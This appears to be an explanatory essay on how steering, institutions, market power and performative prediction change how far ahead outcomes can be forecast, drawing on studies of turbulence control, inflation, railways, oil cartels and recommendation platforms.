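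### Removing the extremes and leaving the chaos

An agent may care only about preventing disasters, and not about where a system is from moment to moment. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller designed for this purpose. They simulated a two-dimensional turbulent fluid whose rate of energy loss usually fluctuates within a narrow range but occasionally jumps to several standard deviations above its average.

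The simulation describes the flow as a sum of more than 16,000 waves. Farazmand and Sapsis had found earlier that, just before a burst, one long wave passes most of its energy to one particular shorter wave. When the long wave weakens, a burst is probably coming. This warning comes about two eddy turnover times before the burst. Its false alarm rate was 0.85 per cent, and its rate of missed bursts was 0.26 per cent.

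The controller damps only the shorter wave, in proportion to the probability of a burst, and most of the time it does nothing. In simulations at four levels of turbulence, the extreme bursts disappeared, while the ordinary fluctuations kept almost the same distribution. The flow was still chaotic, so this kind of control shouldn't help forecast individual eddies. But it did make it possible to predict that energy loss would stay below a dangerous level for as long as the controller worked.

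Understanding the mechanism made a large difference. When Farazmand and Sapsis triggered the same damping by watching the shorter wave instead of the long one, they prevented only some of the bursts. In a case like this, a more intelligent agent could gain a lot by finding the right warning sign, without applying more force.

In *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events in a spatially extended excitable system* (2015), Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz controlled a simulated system without using its equations. The system was a chain of 100 linked units that usually oscillate gently, until a large pulse starts somewhere and travels along the chain. These pulses came about once in 6,500 time units, or roughly 95 ordinary oscillations. To forecast them, the researchers searched a record containing only 13 pulses for past moments that resembled the present one, and assumed that the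 same thing would happen next. The forecasts missed pulses more than 200 time units away but were good at shorter range. They prevented every pulse by applying small, rare nudges to the right part of the chain.

Both results come from simulations. Farazmand and Sapsis suggest testing theirs on a thin layer of salty liquid driven by magnets, where the controller would only have to vary the driving force. The test would still require very fast measurement of the flow, and the bursts in a real liquid might have a different cause. The bursts in their simulation involve the whole flow at once. In 2019 they thought preventing extremes in small, shifting parts of a turbulent fluid was out of reach, because a controller would have to track each one as it formed.

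### Steering compared with reshaping

Ott and colleagues set aside the alternative of making a large change to the system, which is easy to try on the logistic map. At r = 3.9, each step multiplies small deviations from the fixed point by about −1.9. Lowering r to 2.9 changes that factor to about −0.9, so the deviations die out without further control.

| | Steering with r near 3.9 | Reshaping to r = 2.9 |
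|---|---|---|
| Change in r | 0.003 or less, at every step | 1.0, once |
| Where the value settles | 0.744 | 0.655 |
| Small errors without correction | Grow 1.9-fold per step | Shrink by 10% per step |
| Information needed | More than 0.93 bits per step | None |
| If the controller stops | Control lapses in about ten steps | Nothing happens |

The single change is more than 300 times as large as any of the nudges, and it moves the fixed point, so it won't work for an agent that needs a value of 0.744. An agent that mainly wants to know what the value will be can make the change and stop measuring, so it need not worry about delays or a broken sensor.

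There is a similar choice with the turbulent fluid. Its flow is chaotic, with sudden bursts, above a Reynolds number of about 35. This number measures how strongly the fluid is driven relative to its viscosity. At 40, making the fluid about 15 per cent more viscous would bring the number below the threshold and presumably eliminate the bursts. At 100, the viscosity would have to nearly triple. Reshaping is attractive when a system is only just chaotic, or when its parts are easy to change. Nobody can make the atmosphere more viscous, and nobody knows whether economies have a comparable threshold. The people in an economy may also resist being steered.

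A change can make a system much easier to control even if the system remains chaotic. Halving the gap between the pinball disks cuts the growth of errors from fivefold to 2.5-fold per bounce. By the data-rate theorem, the controller then needs 1.32 bits per bounce instead of 2.32. A push of 1 mm can bring back a ball that has strayed by up to 0.67 mm, compared with 0.25 mm before.

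## How rules and standardised infrastructure changed uncertainty

People have been reshaping their surroundings for centuries with laws, contracts, timetables and railway lines. These are supposed to make life more predictable, but few people have compared how well anyone could forecast before and after such a change. Inflation forecasting is the main exception, because economists can rerun old forecasting methods on decades of price records.

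### Rules that make people easier to predict

Other people are often harder to predict than nature. In *Coherence and Flexibility*, the economist Richard Langlois (1986) treats social institutions, such as the convention of driving on one side of the road, as a way of reducing this uncertainty. Langlois measures disorder by entropy, which is highest when every combination of actions is equally likely and zero when the same combination always occurs. If two oncoming drivers each pick a side at random, the four possible combinations are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of entropy, and two of the four end in a crash. Once both always keep right, the entropy falls to zero.

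A driver gains nothing by switching sides of the road alone, so the convention of driving on one side largely enforces itself. As long as it lasts, anyone can predict which side people will drive on in ten years, but not who will be driving.

Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), gave a different reason why people follow rules. A perfectly informed person who responded to every change in circumstances would be very hard to predict. Real people misread situations and choose the wrong response, so they often do better by following rules that exclude some of their options, which makes them easier to predict.

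Suppose that an action is the right one with probability π. The agent takes it with probability r when it is right and with probability w when it is wrong, gaining g or losing l. Keeping the action available pays off only if the expected gain, πrg, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − π)wl. Rearranging this gives Heiner's reliability condition:

r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (l/g)

For example, a bank might consider letting its clerks make unsecured loans. One applicant in ten would repay. A good loan earns the bank £1,000 and a bad one loses it £2,000. Because bad applicants outnumber good ones nine to one and a bad loan loses twice what a good one earns, the bank profits only if its clerks are more than 18 times as likely to approve a good applicant as a bad one. A clerk who approves 90 per cent of the good applicants and 10 per cent of the bad ones is only nine times as likely. The bank does better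 to ban these loans, which also lets applicants predict its decision before they apply.

A better clerk, who approved only 2 per cent of the bad applicants, would have a ratio of 45. The bank should let that clerk decide case by case, but applicants could then no longer work out the decision from a simple rule. Greater competence can therefore make an agent harder for others to predict. If superhuman AI systems took over from people who follow rules of thumb, the world might become less predictable for anyone unable to model those systems.

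Rules have drawbacks even when they work. In *Rule-governed behavior* (1990), Heiner discusses the tendency to ignore relevant information even when it is free. He also describes a trade-off in writing constitutions between getting people to agree on the rules and getting them to keep complying.

Predictable behaviour is weak evidence of a predictable environment, because routine can also arise where surroundings are hard to predict. In a later paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois points out that earlier writers, such as Joseph Schumpeter, had traced routine to surroundings that hardly ever change. Langlois reconciles the two views in his 1986 essay with a game in which an agent has three specialised actions and one general one. A specialised action yields 3 if it suits the circumstances and nothing otherwise, while the general action always yields 2. The specialised actions are worth using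 only if the agent picks the right one more than two thirds of the time.

In completely calm surroundings, the agent repeats one specialised action and earns 3 every time. In very volatile surroundings, it repeats the general action and earns 2. An observer would find the agent equally easy to predict in both cases, even though it earns a third less in the second.

### Trade between strangers

Langlois expected stable surroundings to encourage specialisation, and the economic historian Douglass North gave a similar account of how trade grew. In *Institutions* (1991), he argued that people devise institutions "to create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange". Villagers who know each other can trade with few formal rules, but a merchant who sends goods to a stranger abroad needs some other reason to expect payment.

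Between the 11th and 16th centuries, European merchants gradually developed standard weights, commercial courts and better accounts, which they could use as evidence in disputes. Printed price lists and manuals on exchange rates also made distant markets easier to understand. Lenders needed protection from rulers as well as from dishonest borrowers, and North argues that large capital markets could not develop while a king could seize assets at will.

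The bazaars of North Africa and the Middle East developed differently, with no published prices and only partly standardised weights and measures. Traders made money by knowing more than the other party and making it hard for that party to find things out, so they had little reason to reduce other people's uncertainty. North likewise wrote in *Institutions and the Performance* (2005) that people deliberately change institutions to reduce uncertainty for their own organisations, which need not reduce it for anyone else.

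Marine insurance is an institution that can make a merchant's income more predictable without improving any forecast of which cargoes will be lost. North distinguishes uncertainty, where nobody can work out the probability of a loss, from risk, where an insurer can. Suppose each voyage has a 5 per cent chance of losing a cargo worth £1,000. A merchant with one ship expects to lose £50 on average, but the standard deviation is £218. An insurer covering 400 such voyages also expects to lose an average of £50 per voyage, but the standard deviation of that average is only £11. The insurer can charge a little over £50 per voyage, and the merchant then knows the cost in advance.

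An insured ship is as likely to sink as before, and nobody can predict further ahead which ships will be lost. The insurer's calculations also depend on losses being independent, so a war that sinks many ships at once could ruin the insurer.

These arrangements were expensive. North cites an estimate that the share of American national product devoted to carrying out transactions grew from 25 per cent in 1870 to 45 per cent in 1970. Only some of this spending went towards reducing uncertainty, since the figure includes trade, banking and the ordinary coordination of business. North's historical comparisons make it plausible that merchants could plan further ahead under better institutions, but he does not measure their forecasts.

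### Steadier inflation that was harder to outguess

Central banks steer inflation by changing interest rates. A credible commitment to low inflation also reshapes the economy, because firms and workers start to set prices and wages expecting inflation to stay low.

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared inflation forecasts from 1970–83 with those from 1984–2004. They fitted each method only to data from before the forecast date. Their benchmark predicted inflation from its own past values. A rival method also used unemployment, based on the Phillips curve, the theory that prices tend to rise faster when unemployment is low.

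| Quarters ahead | Benchmark's typical error, 1970–83 (percentage points) | Benchmark's typical error, 1984–2004 (percentage points) | Rival's squared error relative to benchmark, 1970–83 | Rival's squared error relative to benchmark, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 2.38 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.78 |

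The typical error in forecasts one year ahead fell by two thirds. But the rival method, which had beaten the benchmark at every distance before 1984, afterwards beat it only when forecasting one quarter ahead. Compared with an even simpler forecast, that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year, the rival's squared error was 17 per cent lower before 1984 and 66 per cent higher afterwards.

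The benchmark's error exceeded the tolerance of 1 percentage point at all four forecast distances before 1984 and was within it at all four afterwards, so the absolute horizon grew to at least two years. The rival's horizon relative to the benchmark shrank from at least two years to one quarter.

Suppose the variance of inflation falls from 10 to 2 and the predictable share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The error variance falls from 4 to 1.6, but the variance a skilled forecaster can explain falls from 6 to 0.4. The heated greenhouse showed the same pattern.

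The comparison between methods is less certain than the fall in errors. Stock and Watson warn that the ratios have large margins of error, especially eight quarters ahead, where few separate periods can be compared. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* found little change in forecast accuracy using a different benchmark, which relates inflation to both its past and future values. A horizon defined by a baseline can therefore change just because the baseline does.

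Stock and Watson explain the fall in errors by splitting inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary blips. Every quarter, a random shock moves the trend up or down, and it stays there until further shocks move it again. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, they add s² to the variance of the forecast error each quarter. The error they cause reaches a tolerance of A after about

T = A²/s²

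quarters. Stock and Watson estimate that s fell from 0.91 percentage points before 1984 to 0.26 afterwards, while the temporary blips stayed about the same size. With a tolerance of 1 point, T rises from just over one quarter to about 15 quarters, or nearly four years. Errors of this kind grow with the square root of time, much more slowly than in a chaotic system, and halving the size of the shocks quadruples the horizon.

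This is the best-measured case of a longer absolute horizon, but the calculation assumes that the shocks stay small and doesn't show who or what made them smaller. Stock and Watson call better monetary policy the obvious explanation, but warn that obvious explanations are sometimes wrong. Changes in the structure of the economy, deeper financial markets or a run of milder shocks could also have contributed.

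### What the surge of 2021 changed

*Deep-π* (2026), which uses neural networks to estimate the trend in American inflation, finds that monthly surprises were smallest in the 1990s and large again in 2008 and 2021–22, as they had been in the mid-1970s and early 1980s. According to the Chicago Fed, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, stayed between about 1 and 2 per cent from 2011 to 2020 and then passed 5 per cent in 2022.

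Almost nobody foresaw the surge in American inflation in 2021. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, compares average inflation of 6.9 per cent that year with forecasts for the year. In February, the professional forecasters in a long-running survey expected 2.5 per cent. Their forecasts averaged 3.9 per cent across the year's four surveys, although by the last one they had already seen most of the year's price data.

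Stevanović argues that forecasters had relied too heavily on the calm decades. A simple model fitted to the whole record predicted about 3.5 per cent for 2021, but the same model fitted only to 1973–80 came far closer to the actual figure. Adding the model's errors from 1978–79 to its forecast gave 6.8 per cent. It is easier to pick the right decade for comparison after the event, but Stevanović replies that forecasters could see the warning signs by December 2020, when supply chains were under unprecedented strain and commodity prices were rising.

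People who remembered the 1970s also predicted inflation better. In February 2021, Americans over 60 typically expected inflation of 4 per cent over the next year, compared with 3 per cent among those under 40. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6 per cent, while the younger group still expected less than 5. The difference had almost disappeared by 2024, after younger people had lived through a surge themselves. A long calm can thus make forecasts worse when it ends, because people have little recent experience of anything else.

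In Britain, forecasting skill became more valuable after a period of calm inflation ended. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used the tens of thousands of individual prices that British statisticians collect each month to summarise price changes in 11 categories of spending. They trained a machine-learning model on these summaries to forecast inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. Before 2020, a simple forecast based on past inflation was more accurate than the model at every distance. After 2020, the model was more accurate at nearly every distance, and its advantage was largest at the longest ones.

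This is the reverse of what Stock and Watson found when American inflation became steadier. Crude forecasts are more useful for planning when prices are steady, so better data and methods give less of an advantage than when prices are volatile. An AI system that made its surroundings steadier would likewise lose some of the advantage it gets from forecasting well. It might keep an advantage if it knew better than others when the steady period would end.

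The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gives the typical errors, in percentage points, of forecasts that various private and government forecasters published each summer from 2005 to 2024:

| | Current year | Next year | Year after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Unemployment | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

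If forecasters predict inflation of 2 per cent for next year, there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that it will be between 0.3 and 3.7 per cent. That margin of 1.7 points is much larger than the 0.62-point error that Stock and Watson reported for forecasts one year ahead in 1984–2004. The two figures are based on different price measures and methods, but forecasts have probably lost some of their earlier gain in accuracy.

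Forecast errors for inflation stop growing after the second year, as one would expect if the central bank eventually brings inflation back to its target, but errors for interest rates keep growing. Langlois describes a principle from cybernetics, the law of requisite variety, that may explain the difference. To hold an outcome steady, a controller has to vary its own actions at least as much as the disturbances vary. The Federal Reserve's interest rate was close to zero at the end of 2021 and 5.4 per cent two years later. Some of the uncertainty that the bank removes from prices may therefore become uncertainty about the cost of borrowing, which a measure of inflation alone would miss. Twenty years of forecasts with only one great surge are not enough to settle this.

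Projections made in 2026 show the same contrast between the near and the more distant future. In December 2025, Federal Reserve officials expected inflation of 2.4 per cent in 2026. By June they expected 3.6 per cent, a rise Chapman University (2026) attributes to conflict in the Middle East affecting petrol prices. Their projection for core inflation also rose, from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent, according to the FRED Blog. Yet their inflation projection for 2028 stayed at 2.0 per cent. That projection is partly a promise, because the same officials set interest rates, and people can rely on it only as far as they trust the Federal Reserve to act.

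### Keeping one late train from delaying the next

A railway's designers can reduce delays at their source and stop them from spreading. The Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed line opened between Tokyo and Osaka in 1964, has its own track with no level crossings or freight trains. German long-distance trains use some purpose-built high-speed lines, but on much of the network they share track with regional and freight trains.

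Suppose a train runs 10 minutes late and the timetable leaves 2 spare minutes between trains. The next train runs 8 minutes late, the one after that runs 6 minutes late, and so on, so four more trains run late by a total of 20 minutes. With 5 spare minutes between trains, only one more train runs late, by 5 minutes.

Running trains at different speeds uses up this spare time. If a slow train takes 50 minutes over a stretch of track and a fast one takes 30, the fast train has to set off at least 20 minutes later to avoid catching up. When all the trains run at the same speed, planners can use those minutes for extra trains or for slack. Separate track also keeps out delays caused elsewhere, for example by a broken-down goods train or a car stuck on a crossing.

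Small improvements can have large effects where delays spread easily. If each late train makes 0.9 others late on average, 100 initial delays lead to 1,000 late trains in total. If each makes only 0.5 others late, the total is 200. Reducing the spread of delays resembles lowering the growth rate of errors in a chaotic system.

The two countries' operators measure lateness differently. Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, counts a long-distance train as punctual if it arrives less than six minutes late, and leaves out cancelled trains. By this measure, punctuality was 62.5 per cent in 2024, down from 81.8 per cent in 2020. JR Central, which runs the Tokaido line, publishes the average delay per train. This has stayed below two minutes in recent years, even with delays from natural disasters included.

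An average delay can hide a few very long ones, but it still allows a rough comparison. If a third of the trains were six minutes late and the rest were on time, the average would already be two minutes. So at least two thirds of the Japanese trains must have been less than six minutes late. Even this minimum is a larger share than in Germany, and the real gap is probably much wider.

Dedicated track can't explain all of the difference in punctuality between the Tokaido Shinkansen and German trains. The Shinkansen line is a single trunk route, while German trains cross a large network with many junctions, ageing track and frequent building work. German punctuality also fell by 19 points in four years while the basic layout stayed the same. Part of that fall came after the first pandemic year, when traffic was unusually light.

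For passengers on the Tokaido line, a timetable published months ahead is usually almost as accurate as a live update on the day, so they can predict their trains as far ahead as the timetable runs. In Germany, live information adds more because the timetable is less accurate. Earthquakes and typhoons still stop JR Central's trains, and the company can't predict them any further ahead than before.

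To achieve this predictability, Japan needed land, tunnels and viaducts for a separate line, which closes every night for maintenance. The line's trains also can't divert onto most of Japan's older railways, because the rails there are closer together.

### Clocks and containers

Railways also standardised time. In the early 1880s, American towns still set their clocks by the sun, so noon in Boston came about 12 minutes before noon in New York, and the railways ran on dozens of different times. On 18 November 1883, the railways of the United States and Canada adopted a few time zones an hour apart.

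Standard time let passengers compare timetables without converting times, and it removed one source of dangerous mistakes for dispatchers. In towns near the edge of a zone, clocks no longer matched the sun. The difference between two local times had always been predictable, since it depends almost entirely on longitude, so standard time reduced errors and the effort of avoiding them but did not let anyone forecast further ahead.

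Shipping containers made cargo handling more predictable. In the late 1960s, international standards fixed their main dimensions, and lengths of 20 and 40 feet became common. A port with the right crane can now plan to move a container from a ship to a lorry even years before the ship sails, without knowing what will be inside. Ports had to rebuild their docks, and many dockworkers lost their jobs.

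The container standard does not cover when a particular ship will arrive. In early 2022, only about a third of container ships were on schedule, according to the data firm Sea-Intelligence, as congestion at some ports held up ships and containers that other ports were waiting for. Exporters still knew exactly what would fit in a container, but many could not tell their customers which week it would arrive.

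## How monopolies, cartels and platforms changed uncertainty

A container standard can't ensure that a ship reaches port on time, because the ships, docks and lorries belong to different firms with their own plans. A company that owned all of them would depend less on other firms. Economists have long suspected that firms grow large and seek power over their markets partly to reduce this dependence.

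### The quiet life

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty that North later used. Knight thought that where nobody knows the odds and insurers can't help, people need other arrangements, such as the business firm. The owner promises the workers a fixed wage, directs their work and takes the remaining profit or loss. The workers can then plan their spending, but only because the owner has taken on their uncertainty. Knight also listed better forecasting and control of the future as ways to reduce uncertainty.

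The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He meant that monopolists may use their position to take things easy instead of maximizing profit. They can also survive mistakes that would ruin a firm with close rivals.

Suppose two firms each sell a product for £100. The one with close rivals has costs of £95, and the monopolist has costs of £80. An unexpected £3 rise in costs cuts the first firm's profit by 60 per cent but the monopolist's by only 15 per cent. If costs drift up or down at random by about £3 a year, the typical error in a cost forecast reaches £5, the first firm's entire profit, after about three years. It takes about 44 years to reach £20, the monopolist's profit. The monopolist forecasts costs no better than the other firm, but it can plan much further ahead because it can tolerate larger errors.

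In *The New Industrial State* (1967), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large firms manage the market itself, largely replacing it with planning. Ford took about three and a half years to prepare the Mustang, which it launched in 1964. A firm that commits money and specialised machinery that far ahead can't leave prices and sales to chance. Galbraith thought such firms buy their suppliers or sign long contracts with them, keep prices steady and use advertising to shape what customers want.

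Critics replied that the planners had much less control than Galbraith claimed. Ford's Edsel had failed despite heavy advertising less than ten years before the book came out. By 1980, Japanese firms were selling about a fifth of the new cars in the United States, and small companies were building personal computers outside the control of IBM, the dominant computer maker. According to Thesmar and Thoenig (2013), industry leaders have become three times more likely to lose their position than they were in the 1950s. Galbraith may have mistaken an unusually sheltered period for a permanent one, but he could still be right that market power helps a firm to plan while that power lasts.

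### Market power and surprises

Share prices give a rough measure of how often a firm surprises investors, because they move when people learn something they did not expect. Economists usually remove the movements a share has in common with the whole market and call what remains idiosyncratic volatility.

Gaspar and Massa (2006), in *Idiosyncratic Volatility and Product Market Competition*, found that this volatility is lower for firms with high market power, which can charge well above the cost of making one more unit, and in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. They found strong support for the explanations that market power smooths out a firm's ups and downs, as in the example of the £3 cost rise, and that it makes investors less uncertain about the firm.

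Firms also became more volatile during the decades when Galbraith's planners lost ground. Thesmar and Thoenig cite estimates that the ten-year standard deviation of firms' sales or employment growth doubled between 1955 and 2000. Irvine and Pontiff (2009) linked the growing volatility of firms' cash flows to stronger competition. But the trend could have other causes, and Bekaert, Hodrick and Zhang (2012) list several that researchers have proposed, including more spending on research and easier access to outside finance. They also cite a finding that idiosyncratic volatility has no significant trend in the G7 countries.

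Comparisons between industries have a different weakness, because stable conditions may themselves lead to monopoly. A leading firm can keep its lead for decades when technology and demand hardly change. Collusion is also easier in such an industry, since each firm can quickly tell if another is cheating. Monopolists would then have steady profits even if their market power wasn't the cause.

Cuts in import tariffs can help separate the two explanations, because they expose firms to new competition whether or not their industry was calm before. In *Product market competition, idiosyncratic and systematic volatility*, Abdoh and Varela (2017) found that competition raises firm-specific volatility relative to market-wide volatility, and the result held up when they examined large tariff cuts. This suggests that market power itself affects volatility, though the evidence is weaker than an experiment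 would provide because governments don't cut tariffs at random.

Their explanation implies that a monopoly protects a firm from shocks that hit it alone, but not from shocks that hit the whole market. If only one firm's costs rise, a monopolist can charge more without losing customers to rivals, while a firm in a competitive market can't. If everyone's costs rise, prices go up in both kinds of market, so market power makes little difference. A monopoly also passes some of the surprise on to customers, who could have avoided the price rise if they had been able to buy elsewhere.

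Competition creates some uncertainty because firms that expand at the same time can flood their market. Hoberg and Phillips, in *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*, found that cash flows in competitive industries fall sharply after periods of high share valuations, investment and new financing. Analysts' forecasts during these periods are too optimistic. These patterns are weak in concentrated industries. One likely reason is that a firm with few rivals gives more weight to how its own expansion will affect prices.

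This is the most direct evidence that concentration removes a source of forecast errors. But busts in competitive industries follow a regular pattern, and a forecaster who knew that pattern could have expected many of them. Some of the uncertainty came from people failing to use information they already had, which better forecasting could reduce without a monopoly.

### Who controlled the oil

Oil is a good test of how control over a market affects prices, because control changed hands several times and the price record goes back to 1861. In *Three Epochs of Oil*, Dvir and Rogoff (2009) searched this record for dates when the behaviour of prices changed. They predicted each year's price growth from the previous year's and measured volatility as the average size of the errors. This measure is close to the typical error of a simple one-year forecast, although they fitted their model to the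 same prices it had to predict.

They found breaks in volatility around 1878, 1934 and 1972:

| Period | Who could hold back supply | Approximate volatility (1861–78 = 100) | What usually happened after a price shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–78 | Railways | 100 | The price stayed at its new level |
| 1878–1934 | Nobody for long | 50 | The price returned to its trend |
| 1934–72 | American regulators | 17 | The price returned to its trend |
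| 1972–2008 | OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | 50 | The price stayed at its new level |

The last column matters for long-range forecasts. Suppose a new shock of about 20 per cent hits the price every year. If shocks are permanent, the typical forecast error grows to 60 per cent after nine years. If half of the remaining effect fades each year, the error never exceeds about 23 per cent. Between 1878 and 1972, shocks were smaller and did not accumulate, and both of these helped planners.

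The calmest period began after a glut. Drillers found the huge East Texas field in October 1930, and within a year it was producing a million barrels a day. The price fell from $1.10 to 10 cents a barrel, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas's *Railroad Commission Milestones*. The commission, a state agency that had originally regulated railways, limited how much each well could produce. From 1933, the federal government also set quotas for the states.

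*Oil and the Macroeconomy since World War II* (Hamilton, 1983) describes how, each month, the Commission and similar agencies in other states forecast the next month's demand and set production to match. When demand rose or fell, output moved with it and the price stayed mostly the same. The agencies needed to forecast only a month ahead because they could open idle wells or restrict working ones. This was a form of feedback control, and the idle wells allowed it to correct large errors.

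Hamilton adds that the Commission sympathised with the producers. When strikes or foreign crises interrupted supply, it generally let the price jump instead of making up the shortfall. Dvir and Rogoff, however, credit American authorities with raising output during the crises of 1953, 1956 and 1967. Both accounts may be partly right. A sudden rise that Hamilton could see in quarterly data would be small compared with the price changes of the 1860s and 1870s, which averaged 39 per cent a year.

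Hamilton also tested whether economic data could have predicted changes in the oil price between 1948 and 1972. Output, unemployment, wages, the money supply and domestic prices did not help significantly. Import prices did, but only when he included eight quarters of past data. The regulators had prevented most of the price swings caused by the business cycle, leaving jumps caused by events such as Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry and the Suez crisis. As with American inflation after 1984, the price was steadier, but its remaining changes were harder to forecast.

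It is harder to say how much of the calm the Commission caused. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* notes that the Commission was merely one of the most visible of many influences on the price of oil. Regulation also began just after prices collapsed, when some return to calm was likely anyway. Without the East Texas field, the regulators would have had far less idle capacity to use.

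The end of the period is better evidence. American production peaked in 1970, and in March 1971 the Commission let wells run at full capacity for the first time since the Second World War. It kept its legal powers but had no spare oil left to release. Dvir and Rogoff date the return of high price volatility to 1972. Their dates are uncertain by several years, but the timing suggests that spare capacity was much of the reason prices had been stable.

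### Monopolies that made prices wilder

The railways also had a great deal of market power in the 1860s and 1870s, when oil prices were at their most volatile. In 1877, their standard charge for carrying a barrel from the Pennsylvania oilfields to New York was $1.40, more than half the price of the oil, while their cost was at most about 40 cents. Dvir and Rogoff argue that the railways made money by restricting the flow of oil, so when demand rose, the price rose instead of the supply.

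The first long-distance pipeline broke the railways' hold on oil transport in 1879. Standard Oil, which already dominated refining, then built its own pipelines and tried to sell as much oil as it could. The market was calmer under this near-monopoly than it had been under the railways. A powerful firm's effect on uncertainty therefore depends on how it makes its money, because a firm that profits from scarcity has no reason to keep spare supplies ready for everyone else.

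Technology may explain part of the early volatility in oil prices. Levi's *Why Are Oil Prices So Volatile?* presents Hamilton's account of the 1860s alongside Dvir and Rogoff's. In 2009 dollars, the price rose from $11.65 a barrel in 1861 to $110.11 in 1864, then fell to $36.84 by 1867. Hamilton blames wells that ran down quickly or flooded, wartime spending and a new tax on alcohol, which competed with oil as a lamp fuel. None of these causes required a railway monopoly. Levi thinks both accounts could be right, because a restricted supply can turn an ordinary disturbance into a large one.

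Researchers disagree more sharply about OPEC. Dvir and Rogoff blame the volatility after 1972 on its control of supply combined with fast growth in Asia. But Pierru, Smith and Zamrik, in *OPEC's Impact on Oil Price Volatility*, conclude that OPEC's use of spare capacity has reduced volatility, "perhaps by as much as half". They estimated the shocks to supply and demand, allowed for OPEC's mistakes in measuring them, and worked out how prices would have moved without the spare capacity.

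These findings are compatible because they compare OPEC with different things. Dvir and Rogoff compare OPEC's era with a time when American regulators held the spare capacity, while Pierru and colleagues compare it with a version of the same era in which nobody held any. OPEC could be a worse stabiliser than the American regulators were and still be better than none. In *Crude Volatility*, McNally similarly credits Standard Oil, the American regulators and OPEC with varying degrees of success.

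OPEC's hold on the oil market looked weak in 2026. During the American war against Iran, the price of a barrel of American crude ranged between $81 and $119 on one day in March. CME Group, which runs the exchange where crude contracts trade, reports that daily price changes in April had a standard deviation of $6.19, a record. The United Arab Emirates left the cartel the same month, according to Fortune's *OPEC* news page. In November, OPEC and its allies were due to decide how much each member is able to produce, which is the basis for its quota. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision, citing market "uncertainty". A cartel needs its members to agree before it can steady the market, and they find it harder to agree when the market is in turmoil.

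### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The Texas regulators adjusted supply to demand they took as given. A digital platform can also influence demand, because it uses forecasts about people to help choose what to show them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data therefore depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people produce once the firm uses that model, and ℓ for the size of an error, the performative risk is

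PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its expected error on the data that it helps to create. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so a firm that retrained it on those data would get the same model back.

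One of their examples shows that these can be different models. Suppose that half of a site's viewers are football fans. Left alone, 70 per cent of the fans and 30 per cent of the others would click on a certain video. The forecasts also sway people a little. For every 10 points by which the forecast for fans exceeds 50 per cent, another 2 per cent of fans click, and the reverse happens among the others. The formulas of Perdomo and colleagues then give these results:

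| Model | Forecast for fans | Fans who click | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before the site made forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A site that kept retraining would raise its forecast from 70 to 74 per cent, then to 74.8, and settle at 75, where the forecast would be exactly right. But the site could make its errors smaller by forecasting 83 per cent, which is too high. Exaggerating moves the forecast away from the true rate, but it also leads more fans to click, which makes them easier to predict. A firm that cares only about the size of its errors therefore has a reason to make forecasts it knows are wrong.

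When people respond only mildly to forecasts, Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how errors are scored, retraining leads to a stable model and that this model is close to the optimal one. The gap can be much larger when people respond strongly. Suppose that a platform can move an audience from a 50 per cent to a 90 per cent chance of clicking. If a forecast gives the true probability p, its expected squared error is

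p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and 0.09 when p is 90 per cent, so the error falls by almost two thirds even though the platform has learned nothing new about anyone.

Suppose people's behaviour always matches the forecast, so that a forecast of 50 per cent makes half of them click and a forecast of 90 per cent makes nine in ten click. Every forecast is then stable, including 50 per cent, which has the largest expected error. A firm that started at 50 per cent and kept retraining would stay there. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can lead to the model with the highest performative risk even in less extreme cases.

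A good record of accuracy therefore can't show whether a forecaster foresaw an outcome or helped to cause it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain "computationally indistinguishable" from what really happens, meaning no practical test could tell them apart. The paper also questions whether such predictions are worth having.

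### Predictable to whom?

If a platform pushes its whole audience to a 90 per cent chance of clicking, anyone who knows the average can forecast clicks as well as the platform. Shmueli and Tafti describe a more selective method in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020). The platform predicts what each user will do by some later date, then nudges each user towards that prediction in the meantime.

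In an extreme case, this could make users predictable only to the platform. Suppose that the platform tosses a coin for each user to decide whether to predict a click, and that its nudges then make 90 per cent of users do as predicted. Its expected squared error is 0.09. Half of the users still click overall, so an outsider who doesn't know how the coins fell can do no better than forecast 50 per cent for everyone, with an error of 0.25.

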